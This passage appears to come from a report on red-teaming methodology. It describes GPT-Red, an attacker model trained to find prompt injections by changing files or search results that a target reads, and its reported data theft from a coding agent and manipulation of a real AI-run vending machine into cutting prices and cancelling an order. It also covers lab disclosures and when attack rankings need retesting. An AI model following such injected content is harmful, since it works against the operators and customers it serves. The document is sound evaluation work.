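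### GPT-Red, an attacker trained for the job

OpenAI has gone further in building a testing method than anyone else has documented. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained, starting from GPT-5.5, to find prompt injections. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

In each training exercise, GPT-Red can usually change one thing that a target model will read, such as a search result or a file. It tests drafts on the target, observes the results and submits a final version. It earns a reward if the final attack works and follows the rules. The targets train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

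Early versions of GPT-Red trained against one target tended to settle on a narrow type of attack, so the team added more targets. In one experiment with nine targets, attacks that GPT-Red found for one often failed on others. The team also tried training the attacker while keeping the target unchanged. That attacker did better against the target it had trained on and worse against others, so which training method was better depended on the target. The team gives no figures for this result.

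The individual attacks were therefore often specific to one model, but skill at finding them carried over better. The team tested this on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red did best. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it had to write an attack without testing it first, and better than them when it could try drafts on the target.

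GPT-Red also kept its lead over GPT-5.5 on another target and with different tools. Both attacked a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten data-theft scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. In a third test, GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting an item's price, getting an expensive item ordered and put on sale at a low price, and cancelling a customer's order.

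These results are evidence that the ranking of two attackers holds from one OpenAI model to another. They don't show where GPT-Red would rank among published attacks, or how it would rank against another developer's model. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find types of attack that GPT-Red misses, and that it has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's attacks on the new model in the competition scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time, a large improvement on earlier models. But this test has the same weakness as testing R2D2 with GCG, because the attacker also supplied the training data. As a precaution, OpenAI trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half, and kept some kinds of task out of training entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over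 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests.

None of the human competitors' attacks truly succeeded against GPT-5.6, but the competitors had written them for earlier models and could not adapt them to this one. A stricter test would use a strong attacker of a different kind that can adapt to GPT-5.6 and whose attacks were not used to train it.

### What labs and institutes disclose

The *GPT-Red* study explains in some detail how the team chose its test attacks and scenarios. Labs usually report their safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to a standard set of safety evaluations, which is useful for comparing releases. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for the next version has a separate section on prompt injection in agents.

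Fable and Mythos also show why evaluators must name the system they tested and not just the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Filters can change how attacks rank, so the best attack on Mythos in those areas may not be the best on Fable.

The institutes' guidance covers the testing environment in more detail than the choice of attacks. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access a system the way its users do and to reproduce its tools, filters and memory. It recommends covering both harmless and malicious inputs, and it lists comparing results across deployments as an unsolved problem. It doesn't explain how to choose between attack methods, and the NAAIMES document doesn't cover red-team testing, so neither helps an evaluator pick attacks for a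 new model.

Evaluators have good reason to keep some details private. UK AISI reports that Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive material such as insights about jailbreaks. Bazinska and colleagues likewise kept their strongest attacks out of the public data, which also makes it harder for developers to train on them. Evaluators can still report which classes of method they considered, the budget for each, the rule for choosing between them and whether they fixed that rule before seeing the results. Readers need that information to judge whether a low success rate reflects a strong system or a poor choice of attacks.

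### When to rank the methods again

A ranking can go out of date even if the base model stays the same. Rawat and colleagues list fine-tuning, a new system prompt and new documents in a system's storage as reasons to retest, and note that repeated testing quickly becomes expensive. Some changes require much less retesting than others.

| Change | What may happen to the ranking | What to do |
|---|---|---|
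| New model | The order changes, especially if the developer is different or has trained against known attacks | Run a pilot with at least one method from each class |
| New filter or system prompt | The old winner stops working and a weaker attack takes its place | Repeat the pilot with the new protection in place |
| New tool, memory or document store | Attackers gain a route that the old methods never used | Test the new route, including with methods that the old suite left out |
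| New judge | Methods that relied on the old judge's mistakes fall | Score the stored responses again and check a sample from each method by hand |
| New budget | Slow methods overtake fast ones, or the reverse | Read the scores at the new budget from a curve of success against attempts |

The last two changes may need no new runs if the team has kept every response. The exception is an attack that uses the judge to decide what to try next or when to stop, because a different judge would have led it to different responses.
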